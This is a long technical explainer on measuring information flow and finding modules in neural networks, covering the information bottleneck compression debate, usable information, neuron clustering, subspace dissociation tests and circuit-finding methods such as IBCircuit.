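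If the input comes from a finite list instead, I(X;T) is finite and equals the entropy of the input unless two inputs produce exactly the same activations. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that, with sigmoid or tanh neurons, this happens only for a vanishingly small set of weights. Training can therefore change the weights completely without changing I(X;T).

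Using interventions to measure information flow doesn't avoid the problem of infinite mutual information. Ay and Polani showed that if each variable depends only on the one before it, the information flow from one to another equals their mutual information. The layers of a simple feedforward network form such a chain, so the flow between them can also be infinite. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the actual amount finite, but it then depends largely on the number format. A rule that picks the boundary with the least information crossing it can't rank boundaries when that amount is infinite for all of them.

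### Do networks compress what they learn?

These results matter for a well-known claim about deep learning. In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested treating each layer of a network as a bottleneck summary T of the input X, where Y is the correct answer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested this in 2017 by tracking I(X;T) and I(T;Y) as networks learned. According to *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), they reported two phases. Both quantities rose at first, then I(X;T) fell while I(T;Y) stayed about the same, as if the network were discarding irrelevant details of its input. They argued that this compression is why trained networks do well on new examples.

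Saxe and colleagues challenged the claim in 2018. They saw compression in networks with tanh neurons but not with ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input and leave positive inputs unchanged. The ReLU networks still did well on new examples, according to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025).

The argument about constant information rules out compression even in the original tanh network. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true I(X;T) was 12 bits throughout training. But they plotted the information left after sorting the activations into bins. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves approached a constant 12 bits.

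A single neuron shows how bins create apparent compression. Goldfeld and colleagues considered a tanh neuron with four possible inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, which has to separate 3 from the others. Suppose it outputs tanh(0.3x) early in training and tanh(3x − 6) later. The early outputs are about −0.72, −0.29, 0.29 and 0.72. If each bin is 0.1 wide, these fall into different bins, so the estimate is 2 bits. Later, the first three outputs are between −1 and −0.995, in a single bin, and the fourth is 0.995, so the estimate drops to 0.81 bits. The true information is still 2 bits, because the four outputs are all different.

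Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that these experiments had detected a real effect, which was clustering. As a network learns, inputs of the same class move closer together in activation space, so more of them share a bin. To study this, they trained networks with a little random noise added to every hidden neuron, which makes I(X;T) finite and sensitive to the weights. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would give almost exactly 2 bits early on and about 0.84 later, close to the binned estimates. Their noisy networks compressed only in some cases, but I(X;T) always followed the degree of clustering. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed the literature and likewise found that the reported compression was often geometric.

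In 2025 and 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether compression is a regular phase of training and what it means. *Conjugate Learning Theory* describes the findings on whether the phase occurs as inconsistent and attributes this to the difficulty of estimating mutual information. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) explains the late loss of superfluous information by shrinking variation within each class, which fits the clustering account. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* reports compression phases with five activation functions, but it redefines the bottleneck to get them. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) extends the idea to language models and describes their training as lossy compression. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists some results in which ReLU networks do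 compress when the task's input contains both relevant and irrelevant information.

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) reports the cleanest test so far. They trained 375 networks whose measured neurons could output only 0 or 1, so the information was finite without bins or added noise. They measured compression as the fall in I(X;T) from its highest value to its average over the end of training. Every group of experiments showed some compression, and in a large majority of groups it was at least 25 percent. One network recognised handwritten digits with 96.8 percent accuracy, and its last hidden layer ended up with little more than the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten digits.

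But compression did not reliably go with better performance. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated 19 correlations between the information left in a layer and accuracy on held-out examples, across different tasks, network designs and layers. More compression went with significantly higher accuracy in 4 cases and significantly lower accuracy in 12. They suggest that a layer can lose information either by dropping irrelevant details or by failing to learn the task, though they don't think this explains every case. The networks were small, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, compression now looks weak as a general explanation of why networks cope with new examples.

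### What it takes to make the bits finite

Shared information is finite in the binary networks, but it is still hard to measure. A layer of 20 binary neurons has about a million possible states. With too few examples, nearly every one produces a different state, and the estimated entropy approaches log₂ of the number of examples, whatever the true entropy is. Nothnagel and Geiger trust estimates from a test set of 10,000 images only for layers of up to ten neurons. If eight neurons each output one of 256 values, a reliable estimate could take about 10³⁵ examples.

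The LessWrong group's bins would have the same problem. Twenty neurons with ten bins each have 10²⁰ possible states, so almost every training image would get its own state.

Adding noise is the best justified of these remedies, and small amounts barely affect accuracy. On handwritten digits, a network without noise made about 50 errors on the validation set, and so did one with a noise level of 0.05. At 0.2 the number rose to 86, and at 0.5 to about 2,200. The main difficulty is estimating the shared information, because in the worst case the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. For one of their plots, Goldfeld and colleagues would have needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of at most about a tenth of the plot's scale. They used 4 million, after checking that the estimates had stopped changing.

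The noise level also affects the amount of information measured. If an activation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, noise of 0.1 leaves 3.3 bits and noise of 0.01 leaves 6.6. Doubling every activation in a ReLU layer and halving the layer's outgoing weights also raises the information at a fixed noise level, without changing what the network computes. Goldfeld and colleagues avoid some of this arbitrariness by including the noise during training, so that the network adapts to it. An analyst given a finished network can't do that and has to choose a noise level.

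### Information that nobody can use

Even a finite, accurate estimate of shared information might measure the wrong thing. Erik Jenner made this point in a comment on *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (2023), where Wentworth had suggested that an untrained network loses nearly all the information in its input. Jenner imagined a network with random weights, an invertible activation function such as tanh, and as many neurons in every layer as in the input. A random square matrix is invertible with probability 1, so every layer can be reversed and the output contains all the information in the input, even though the network has learned nothing.

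If the input were a photograph, the output would look like static. Somebody who knew all the weights could undo the layers one by one and recover the photograph, but a simple classifier might learn very little from the output. Jenner concluded that mutual information does not measure whether information is easy to use, and Wentworth thought this was probably right, at least for the simplest way of modelling networks.

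Amjad and Geiger had made a similar criticism of the information bottleneck. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible change of representation, so it doesn't measure how simple or robust a representation is. Suppose a layer outputs one number, and the task is to tell cats from dogs. In one network, all cats give a number near 0 and all dogs a number near 1. In another, cats give even multiples of 0.001 and dogs give odd ones. Both outputs identify the animal perfectly, but in the second network a change of just 0.001 turns a cat's number into a dog's.

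Jenner suggested replacing mutual information with something like usable information, which counts only what a limited observer can extract. The analyst first chooses a family V of allowed predictors, for example all those that put a weighted sum of the activations through a sigmoid to get a probability. Let H_V(Y) be the fewest bits per outcome, on average, with which any predictor in V can encode Y without seeing X, and let H_V(Y|X) be the same figure when it does see X. Then

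I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals the ordinary mutual information. Suppose Y is the exclusive-or of two fair bits. Together, the two bits contain 1 bit of information about Y. But the best weighted-sum predictor needs 1 bit on average to encode Y whether or not it sees the two bits, so the usable information for such predictors is zero. If a hidden layer computes the exclusive-or and outputs it as a single number, the usable information in that layer is 1 bit.

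Processing can therefore increase usable information, though it can never increase mutual information. The measure is meant to capture this increase, which reflects the work a network does. In the earlier example, B's division increases usable information if V is too limited to divide. But several arguments about summaries and distant parts rely on the rule that processing cannot add information, so they don't carry over to usable information. The telephone theorem, for instance, depends on information never increasing from one step to the next.

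The result also depends on V. Analysts often choose weighted sums for V because they are easy to compute, but other parts of a network may be able to compute much more. It would make sense to let V be whatever the receiving part can compute, but the analyst would first have to know where that part begins and ends, which is what they were trying to find out.

Wentworth proposed a different remedy, which keeps mutual information but treats the weights as unknown. Suppose X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a network multiplies it by a weight that is also 1 or −1. Someone who knows the weight can recover X from the output, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but it is zero for someone who thinks both weights are equally likely. Similarly, the output in Jenner's example would be close to useless to an observer who didn't know the random weights. Wentworth noted that this approach might not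 be computationally feasible. It also describes a collection of possible networks, whereas someone looking for modules usually wants to understand a particular one.

### Counting directions instead of bits

In the same discussion, Wentworth suggested looking at derivatives. In a table of these derivatives, each entry is the rate at which one activation in C changes when one activation in B changes slightly. The rank of the table is the number of independent directions in which small changes to B can move C. If C consists of b₁ + b₂ + b₃ and twice that sum, the rank is 1, because B affects C only through the sum. The mutual information would be infinite, but the rank shows that the interface is a single number.

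Derivatives share the main advantage of interventions, which is that they measure how C changes when only B changes. They even work for the exclusive-or circuit, where C = A + B − 2AB for bits and the derivative with respect to B is 1 − 2A. This is 1 when A is 0 and −1 when A is 1, so B's influence shows up on every input. The influence disappears only if the analyst averages the derivative over inputs, as it did in the plain flow.

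A derivative describes only very small changes, however. A neuron that switches abruptly from 0 to 1 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, even though it can transmit a bit. Jenner's random network has the highest possible rank, so this measure doesn't detect unusable information either. In a real network, almost no direction has exactly zero effect. The table's singular values measure how strongly changes in each direction carry over, and the analyst has to decide which are small enough to ignore.

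A commenter tried this on an untrained network with the same design as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and calculated how changes at the first layer affected the last. Many singular values were close to zero, but many others were not much smaller than the largest.

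## What have searches for modules in trained networks found?

Researchers who look for modules in trained networks rarely measure how many bits cross a boundary, because that number is hard to estimate and may be infinite. They use substitutes, such as the sizes of the weights, the similarity of neurons' responses, or the damage from disabling a group of neurons. Some of these come much closer than others to testing whether the rest of the network could function with only a short summary of a group's activity.

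### Clustering neurons by their weights

The simplest substitute needs no data at all. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned each network into a graph. The nodes are neurons, and the strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. They then looked for groups X_i with a low normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i).

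W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave the group, and vol(X_i) is the total strength of each neuron's links, summed over all neurons in the group. Each term is the probability that a random walker inside the group leaves it at the next step. The criterion is therefore related to the random-walk method of Ziv and colleagues, but it considers only one step and doesn't use mutual information.

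Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups. Twelve equal groups chosen without regard to the weights would score about 11, because eleven twelfths of each group's links would lead outside it. Untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons scored only slightly better, between 10.2 and 10.4. Training on pictures of handwritten digits or clothing lowered the score under nearly every training method. The exception combined a penalty on the absolute size of the weights with pruning, which removed 90 percent of the weights.

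A lower score might only mean that training makes a few weights very large. To check, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered the shuffled networks too. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, tended to make networks more clusterable than their shuffled versions. A mid-sized convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, was typically no more clusterable than its shuffled versions unless its training included both dropout and pruning. But six large convolutional networks that other researchers had trained to classify images were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions.

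Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with images of two digits side by side, where the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. In a control task, the two digits were the same, and that digit was the answer. Networks trained on the sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions, but their raw scores were no better, so the evidence is mixed.

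Lopsided cuts were a problem here too. Some networks scored close to zero because a small group of neurons had almost no links to the rest, even though dividing by vol(X_i) is meant to discourage such cuts. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks until the score was well above zero.

Weights are also only a rough measure of how much information neurons pass on. A large weight transmits no information if the sending neuron's output never changes, and many small weights can together transmit a lot.

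Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether groups like these have specific functions. They clustered neurons by weights or by correlations between activations, split each cluster by layer, and compared each piece with 19 random, same-sized sets of neurons from the same layer. They called a piece important if disabling it reduced accuracy, and coherent if its neurons tended to respond to the same image features.

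The pieces were important more often than chance would predict, but not always more important than random sets on average. Both can be true because the main statistic gives extra weight to the highest-ranking pieces, so a network with a few crucial pieces and many useless ones would score well. The pieces were also reliably more coherent than random sets, except when the feature was the class label. These results are decent evidence that some pieces are specialised, but much weaker evidence that the whole network divides into modules.

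### What a neuron responds to and what it affects

Suppose two neurons both respond to closed loops in handwritten digits, but one raises the network's score for 8 and the other lowers its score for 1. We would group them together if we sorted neurons by what they respond to, but not if we sorted them by how they affect the output.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared these two approaches on 249 small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They used two upstream measures of similarity, which depend on how the input affects the neurons:

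- how strongly the two activations vary together across images
- how similarly the two neurons respond to small changes in the pixels.

They also used two downstream measures, which depend on how the neurons affect the output:

- how similarly small changes in the two neurons move the network's outputs
- how much the effect of one neuron on the network's error depends on the other.

Each measure had a normalised version, making eight in all. For every measure, they searched for the grouping with the highest Newman–Girvan modularity, Q.

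The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures. But the two families agreed little with each other, even for the same layer of the same network, and training increased their agreement only slightly. Much of the agreement among downstream measures already existed in untrained networks, while the agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training.

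Treating a module as a black box requires a summary of what the rest of the network uses, so the downstream measures are closer to the information bottleneck. The upstream measures would put the duck counter and the shadow counter into one module, as mutual information does. But none of the measures is in bits, and all of them compare only two neurons at a time. They also average over images before removing the sign, so opposite effects can cancel. As a result, two inputs to an exclusive-or can look unrelated even on a downstream measure.

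Dropout raised Q more than any other training method Lange and colleagues tried, with little change in the number of clusters. They had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. They concluded that dropout makes the neurons within a cluster behave like copies of one another, so that if one is switched off, another can supply the same information. They thought this might also explain why dropout made weights more clusterable in the study by Filan and colleagues.

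A cluster of duplicate neurons would easily pass an information bottleneck test, since one neuron's activation summarises the whole cluster. But the cluster has hardly any internal detail for that summary to leave out. A short interface is useful to an analyst only if the subsystem behind it does something complicated, so interpreting a modularity score also requires some measure of the complexity inside each module.

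### Finding the neurons that relay a signal

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to an information bottleneck. They looked for the smallest set of hidden neurons that carries the information about a digit from a network's input to its output. The shared information of three variables is

I(X_in; X_out; Y) = I(X_in; X_out) − I(X_in; X_out | Y).

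Here X_in is the correct label, X_out is the network's answer and Y is the state of the hidden neurons. The formula gives the part of the match between label and answer that passes through Y. Relay information is this quantity for a chosen set of neurons, given the states of the neurons outside the set.

Hintze and Adami compared two networks with 20 hidden tanh neurons each. They trained the first on all ten digits. They built the second from ten separate networks, each with two hidden neurons and trained to recognise one digit. The second network served as a control, because they knew which neurons it used for which digit.

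Their search starts with all 20 neurons and repeatedly removes the one that contributes least. This takes 210 evaluations, while checking every possible set takes about a million. On a desktop computer, the search took 30 seconds and the full check took 24 hours. In the full check, fewer than 0.9 percent of the sets carried more information than the ones the search had chosen.

In the control network, the method identified the right pair of neurons for each digit, apart from some noise. In the ordinary network, it found no such structure. Information about each digit was spread over many neurons, and any modules would have overlapped heavily. Many of the neurons that relayed information were also individually dispensable, because others carried the same information.

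To test whether the relayed information mattered, Hintze and Adami knocked out sets of neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Relay information and set size together explained at least 75 percent of the variation in damage in the control network and at least 45 percent in the ordinary one. Relay information was the much stronger factor in both. The weaker result for the ordinary network would be expected if its neurons can substitute for one another.

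Like an information bottleneck, the method aims to preserve information about a target while discarding as much as possible. But it measures the size of a summary in neurons instead of bits, and the summary has to be a list of neurons. As in the three-bit majority example, a list of variables can be a poor summary even when a good short one exists. If the network passed on a digit in a single weighted sum of all 20 neurons, this search would still find the information spread across all of them.

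Hintze and Adami's measurements can also miss some of the signal, because they reduced each activation to 0 or 1 while the network computes its answer from the exact values. The 60,000 training images cover only a small fraction of the possible states, though Hintze and Adami argue that the errors are small because the label has only 3.3 bits of entropy. They estimate that the search could handle 1,000 neurons in a day, but that covers only the computing time, and a network of that size would have an astronomical number of possible states.

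### Neurons, rotations and general linear maps

Suppose a network needs a number a for one task and a number b for another. One neuron outputs a + b and another outputs a − b. Neither neuron is specialised, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis that depends only on a and one that depends only on b. If the neurons instead output a + b and b, no rotation separates the two numbers, because the directions in which a and b move the activations aren't perpendicular. A general linear map can still separate them, since subtracting the second neuron's output from the first's recovers a.

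In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) compared these three levels. They multiplied the activation vector by a matrix and divided the result into a subspace for function A, a subspace for function B, and a remainder. At the neuron level, the matrix may only reorder the neurons. At the next level, it may rotate the activation vector. At the last, it may be any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions too much more than others.

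For recurrent networks, which feed their state back into themselves at every time step, they trained each subspace to contain enough information for its own task. They then ran the network on new trials and set one subspace to zero at every step. The separation score is

max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop).

The intended drops are the accuracy lost on task A when subspace A is removed and on task B when subspace B is removed. The unintended drops are the accuracy lost on the other task in each case. A high score requires a double dissociation, in which each lesion harms one function and spares the other. Neuropsychologists use the same test on patients with brain damage.

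In one experiment, networks received noisy motion and colour signals together and had to report whichever one a cue indicated. They averaged 87.2 percent accuracy on both.

| Part set to zero | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so these averages give a score of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The maximum score is 1, but the score could hardly exceed 0.37 on this task because guessing between two answers is right 50 percent of the time. The score was close to zero at the levels of neurons and rotations.

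The main experiment used networks with 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks. Two of these tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli, have no computation in common.

| Activation function | Neurons | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Other researchers had earlier analyzed single neurons and concluded that tanh networks are not modular. The lower row shows that the two tasks do depend on different parts of the network's state, but these parts don't correspond to particular neurons. Searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the score only from 0.00 to 0.08.

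In the softplus row, the general linear map scores slightly lower than the rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the rotation, and the search must have missed it. The scores therefore measure only the separation that the search found, and more may exist.

### Could a flexible map create the modules?

A sufficiently flexible transformation might separate any two functions, even if the network does not. Saha and colleagues tested this in several ways in their appendix. For the motion and colour networks, they generated random maps that stretched space by the same amounts as the learned maps but in different directions. The random maps scored 0.0009 on average and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps.

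The method also correctly failed to separate two tasks from the ones they build on. One of the 11 tasks repeats another with an added delay, and a third uses the same comparison but adds a cue about which stimuli to attend to. Even with the most favourable settings, the highest score for either task paired with the one it builds on was 0.052. The results for the recurrent networks therefore seem sound.

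The experiments on image and language models tested retrieval, although the paper's abstract describes content and style, and syntax and meaning, as dissociating when the researchers remove subspaces. For each image, Saha and colleagues found its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many had the same style or content. In an image model called Swin-Base, style matches were 1.1 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace at the neuron level, 7.2 times with a rotation and 16.1 times with a general linear map. The corresponding figures for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3.

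Most of the other image models followed the same pattern, but the ResNet family of widely used convolutional networks hardly separated style at any level. In GPT-2 XL, the largest language model tested, syntax and meaning each had a subspace of their own with a general linear map, but not at the neuron level. Shuffling the style and content labels for Swin-Base removed the separation, so the separation was not an artifact of the map. Content could not be separated from the digit an image showed, as expected, because the content determines the digit.

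Retrieval shows how a model arranges information but not whether the model uses that arrangement. For example, in the motion and colour networks, a standard method found one direction that tracked motion and another that tracked colour, each accounting for about three quarters of the variation. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. As a next step, Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace and testing object recognition.

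Even a successful double dissociation shows only that a network can perform one task without a particular subspace. A test for an information bottleneck would instead measure how much information the subspaces exchange and how short a summary of one would be enough for the other. In the network with 11 tasks, each trial involves a single task, so two subspaces never need to do their separate jobs at the same time. In the motion and colour networks, removing the remainder lowered performance by about 15 percentage points on both tasks, so neither subspace is a self-contained module.

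Mutual information doesn't change under an invertible map, so a bottleneck summary of a whole layer is equally good whichever axes describe the layer, and the bottleneck gives no reason to start from neurons. A search for module boundaries does depend on the axes, because a partition divides a particular list of variables. A partition of neurons can't express a boundary between two subspaces that are not aligned with the neuron axes.

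### Limiting the information that each component passes on

*IBCircuit* applies the bottleneck's objective directly to a language model. A circuit is a part of a model that is enough to perform a particular task. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, searched for the circuit C in a whole model G that minimises

−I(Y;C) + β I(G;C),

where Y is the model's output on the task. As in Murphy and Bassett's distributed bottleneck, a larger β means stronger compression, which here gives a smaller circuit.

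Neither term is practical to compute, so they added adjustable noise to every component and optimised bounds on the two terms. The activation h_i of component i becomes

λ_i h_i + (1 − λ_i) ε_i,

where ε_i is random noise with the same average and spread as the component's usual activation. If λ_i is 1, the component works normally, and if it is 0, it transmits only noise. For an activation that follows a bell curve, λ_i = 0.5 lets through half a bit and λ_i = 0.9 lets through about 3.2 bits.

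Training adjusts every λ_i together. The training objective penalises differences between the noisy model's output and the original output, and also penalises the information that gets through the noise. The components with the highest λ_i then form the circuit. The same method works on the connections between components.

Many other methods test components one at a time, and most need altered inputs designed for each task. ACDC removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Attribution patching instead uses derivatives to estimate the effects of all such changes at once. *IBCircuit* doesn't need altered inputs to find a circuit, though Bian and colleagues used them to test the result.

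*IBCircuit* compares its method with others mainly on the small version of GPT-2, using two tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out. In the first, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to somebody, and the model has to predict "Mary". The method recovered the known attention heads better than its rivals, and its small circuits kept more of the model's preference for the right name. For circuits with more than 90 components, other methods did better.

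In the second task, the model completes a sentence about a war that began in 1741 with a year later than 1741. *IBCircuit* recovered the known circuit less well than ACDC, and its circuits performed worse when they had few components. Bian and colleagues suggest that the task is harder for their method because many answers are correct. When they selected connections instead of components, *IBCircuit* did better than the rival methods on both tasks. In GPT-2 XL, which has about 2.2 million connections, its circuits also did better than those from attribution patching when they kept between 30,000 and 70,000 connections.

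They also removed each part of the objective in turn. Performance on the first task collapsed without the requirement to match the original output, but the method recovered the known circuit only slightly less well without the penalty on information. On the second task, the penalty worked better than another way of encouraging small circuits, except when the circuits were very small. Compression helps, but much of the method's success seems to come from training all the components together to reproduce the output.

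Of these studies, this one has the objective most like the original bottleneck, but it looks for circuits rather than module boundaries. A circuit is the set of components that one task needs, and circuits for two tasks may share components. The objective also doesn't require a circuit to interact weakly with the rest of the model. The method applies noise to each component separately, so, like the distributed bottleneck, it can't mix components before compressing them.

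### What a valid decomposition has to preserve

An analyst can always cut a network into smaller pieces, so Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, proposed requirements for when the result counts as a decomposition. They studied classifiers and made one component for each class. Each component is a copy of the network with some neurons removed, and it outputs a score for its class. The class with the highest score becomes the answer. There are three requirements:

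- The combined components may disagree with the original network on at most 10 percent of difficult inputs, with an allowance for sampling error. Difficult inputs are the fifth of the inputs on which the original network's top two scores are closest.
- The neurons that any two components share may make up at most half of all the neurons that either one uses.
- Each component must leave out at least 30 percent of the original neurons.

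The first condition focuses on difficult inputs because two networks can have the same average accuracy and still behave differently on inputs where small changes affect the answer. The other conditions rule out the trivial solution of copying the whole network once for each class.

Lee and colleagues trained a mask for each component that decided which neurons to keep, without changing the weights. They then compared these masks with other ways of removing neurons or weights. For BERT-small, a language model trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, the results were:

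| How the researchers chose what to keep | Disagreement on difficult inputs | Largest overlap | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained masks, even start | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| Trained masks, starting from the largest weights | 12.7% | 0.92 | No |
| Single weights, by size and activity | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |
| Whole neurons, by size and activity | 38.0% | 0.99 | No |
| Whole neurons, by mutual information with the class | 34.9% | 0.87 | No |

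Removing single weights preserved the network's answers almost perfectly, but only because every class kept nearly the same subnetwork. Keeping the neurons whose activations share the most information with the class labels neither preserved the answers nor gave the classes distinct subnetworks. This shows that ranking neurons one by one with an information measure is a poor shortcut. It isn't evidence against the information bottleneck, which judges neurons jointly and can combine them.

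Only the combination in the top row passed. The same kind of model failed the test when its task was to sort news articles into four classes, with 21 percent disagreement. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed under every setting that Lee and colleagues tried. Making the image models' components more distinct reduced accuracy near the boundaries, and preserving that accuracy required the components to overlap. According to the abstract, language models largely preserve their behaviour under decomposition and image models frequently don't. The claim about language models is too broad, because they passed on only one of two tasks.

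Even the successful case shows only weak modularity. Each component kept half of the neurons. Two halves chosen at random would share a quarter of all the neurons and together use three quarters, giving an overlap of 0.33. The largest overlap between the trained masks was 0.36, so they were about as distinct as random ones, and passing the test doesn't mean that each class has its own neurons. The components also varied in quality. Their disagreement on difficult inputs ranged from 1.7 percent for the best class to 50.7 percent for the worst. The combined answer was better because other components could make up for the weak ones' errors.

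Each of these components computes its own score from the input and receives nothing from the others, so they aren't modules that exchange information. A network could therefore meet the requirements even if its internal parts interact strongly, as long as it can produce each class's score with half its neurons.

### Dividing the parameters by description length

Another approach divides the weights instead of the neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for components that add up to the network's original parameters. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for each input. Together, these conditions favour a short description of the mechanisms used for each input. A component can extend over several layers, and two components can use the same neuron. The method recovered the known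 mechanisms in small artificial networks.

This is closer to compression than counting neurons is, but it compresses the description of how the network computes, whereas an information bottleneck compresses the state that one part passes to another. A mechanism with a very short description, such as copying a thousand numbers unchanged, may need a very wide interface.

### How far the answer depends on the method

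In these studies, ordinary training seldom gave each function its own neurons. Hintze and Adami found this for digits, Saha and colleagues for tasks in tanh networks and for style and content, and Lee and colleagues for classes of images. The clearest exception is the softplus network, where ablating neurons separated the two unrelated tasks. It had the same size and tasks as the tanh network, so whether modules correspond to separate groups of neurons depends partly on the activation function.

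The searches have also consistently found structure in trained networks. Many networks are more clusterable than shuffled networks with the same weights, some clusters matter more than random groups of neurons, and some subspaces separate tasks far better than random ones. But a network can have this much structure without dividing into clearly separate parts.

The modules a search finds depend heavily on its method. Lange and colleagues found different modules in the same layer when they switched from upstream to downstream measures. Saha and colleagues got a score of 0.00 or 0.47 from the same kind of network, depending on which pieces they used. This also makes it unclear how far Hintze and Adami's negative result generalizes. They looked only for groups of neurons in a tanh network, where such a search is most likely to miss separate subspaces. Their experiment doesn't show whether a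 rotation would have revealed ten modules, one for each digit.

The results also depend on which functions researchers look for. Saha and colleagues, Bian and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues each started with a list of tasks, properties or classes and looked for the parts of the network responsible for them. This approach could miss clear modules that match nothing on the list. Clustering by weights or similarity avoids this problem, but researchers then have to find out what the clusters do, and a high score may only reflect redundant copies.

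None of these studies measured how many bits one group of neurons has to pass to the rest of the network. A direct test would replace everything a candidate module sends out with a summary of limited size and record how the network's performance changes as the summary shrinks. Repeating the test for random groups of the same size, and for subspaces as well as neurons, would show whether the candidate needs to send unusually few bits.

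## Why would learning produce narrow channels, and can they be imposed?

Training rewards a network for good answers, and a network in which every part depends on every other can answer as well as a modular one. So if a learned system has narrow channels between its parts, something besides performance must explain them. Biologists had the same question about why living things are modular, and tested two explanations by simulating evolution.

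### Changing goals and costly connections

Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small logic circuits on a computer. The circuits came out modular when the goal changed every 20 generations but kept its sub-goals, and tangled when the goal stayed the same. For example, the goal switched from (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W) to the same expression with OR in place of AND. In a modular circuit, a separate part computes each XOR, taking in two bits and passing on only one. Such a circuit can switch goals by changing a few gates at the end, while a tangled one may need changes throughout.

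*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) uses a simplified model to show how such modularly varying goals produce modules and speed up evolution. But according to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting*, the effect appears only when the environment changes at certain rates, and it doesn't always appear in other types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change in this way.

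The other explanation is that networks are under pressure to use few connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks with and without a penalty for connections. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, each network received eight pixels as input and had to detect whether there was an object on both the left and the right. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly to new problems. Adding the penalty made the networks significantly more modular and quicker to adapt. The likely reason is that a network can process each side separately, so a connection between the two halves adds as much to the penalty as any other but contributes little to performance.

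Both explanations require a task that splits into nearly separate subtasks. They explain little about a network that trains on one fixed goal with no penalty on its connections, as most artificial networks do.

### Channels that have to be paid for

In *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, Wentworth suggests that neural networks and brains start out with parts that barely communicate. This explanation needs neither changing goals nor an explicit penalty. He compares the parts to a few hundred 19th-century fur trappers spread over half of Montana, who are isolated by default and have to make an effort to send a message. Twelve people living in a small house in the same century, by contrast, can't help knowing what the others are doing and have to work for privacy.

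If so, information can travel from one end of a network to the other only once training has adjusted every piece along the path. The selection this requires should grow roughly with the number of pieces. Training would then create a channel only where the channel improves performance, and keep it about as small as the task allows. Wentworth presented this as an intuitive story and did not defend its starting assumption.

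He also argued that when two distant parts of a network process two distant parts of an image, training favours a channel between them only if those parts of the image share information. If only the kind of information described by the telephone theorem survives over long distances, then long-range channels inside the network should carry the same summaries that matter at long range in the world outside it. But the world may also contain summaries that the network never learns.

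Wentworth saw a loophole, because channels can come in bundles. Evolution might favour nerve cells for delivering one valuable message, and the same cells would then carry many others. He suggested checking how the strength of an unwanted channel changes as the wanted one grows, but did not yet know how to define this precisely.

### Is an untrained network really quiet?

Jenner's random but invertible network casts doubt on the starting assumption because it loses no information. Another commenter, MadHatter, expected an untrained transformer (the type of network used in GPT-2) to resemble the crowded house, because its many small random weights would spread a little information everywhere.

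MadHatter tested this by estimating the mutual information between GPT-2's activations and those of an untrained network of the same size. The trained model stood in for knowledge of the environment. The estimate fell from about 142 at the first layer to about 98 at the last and never came close to zero.

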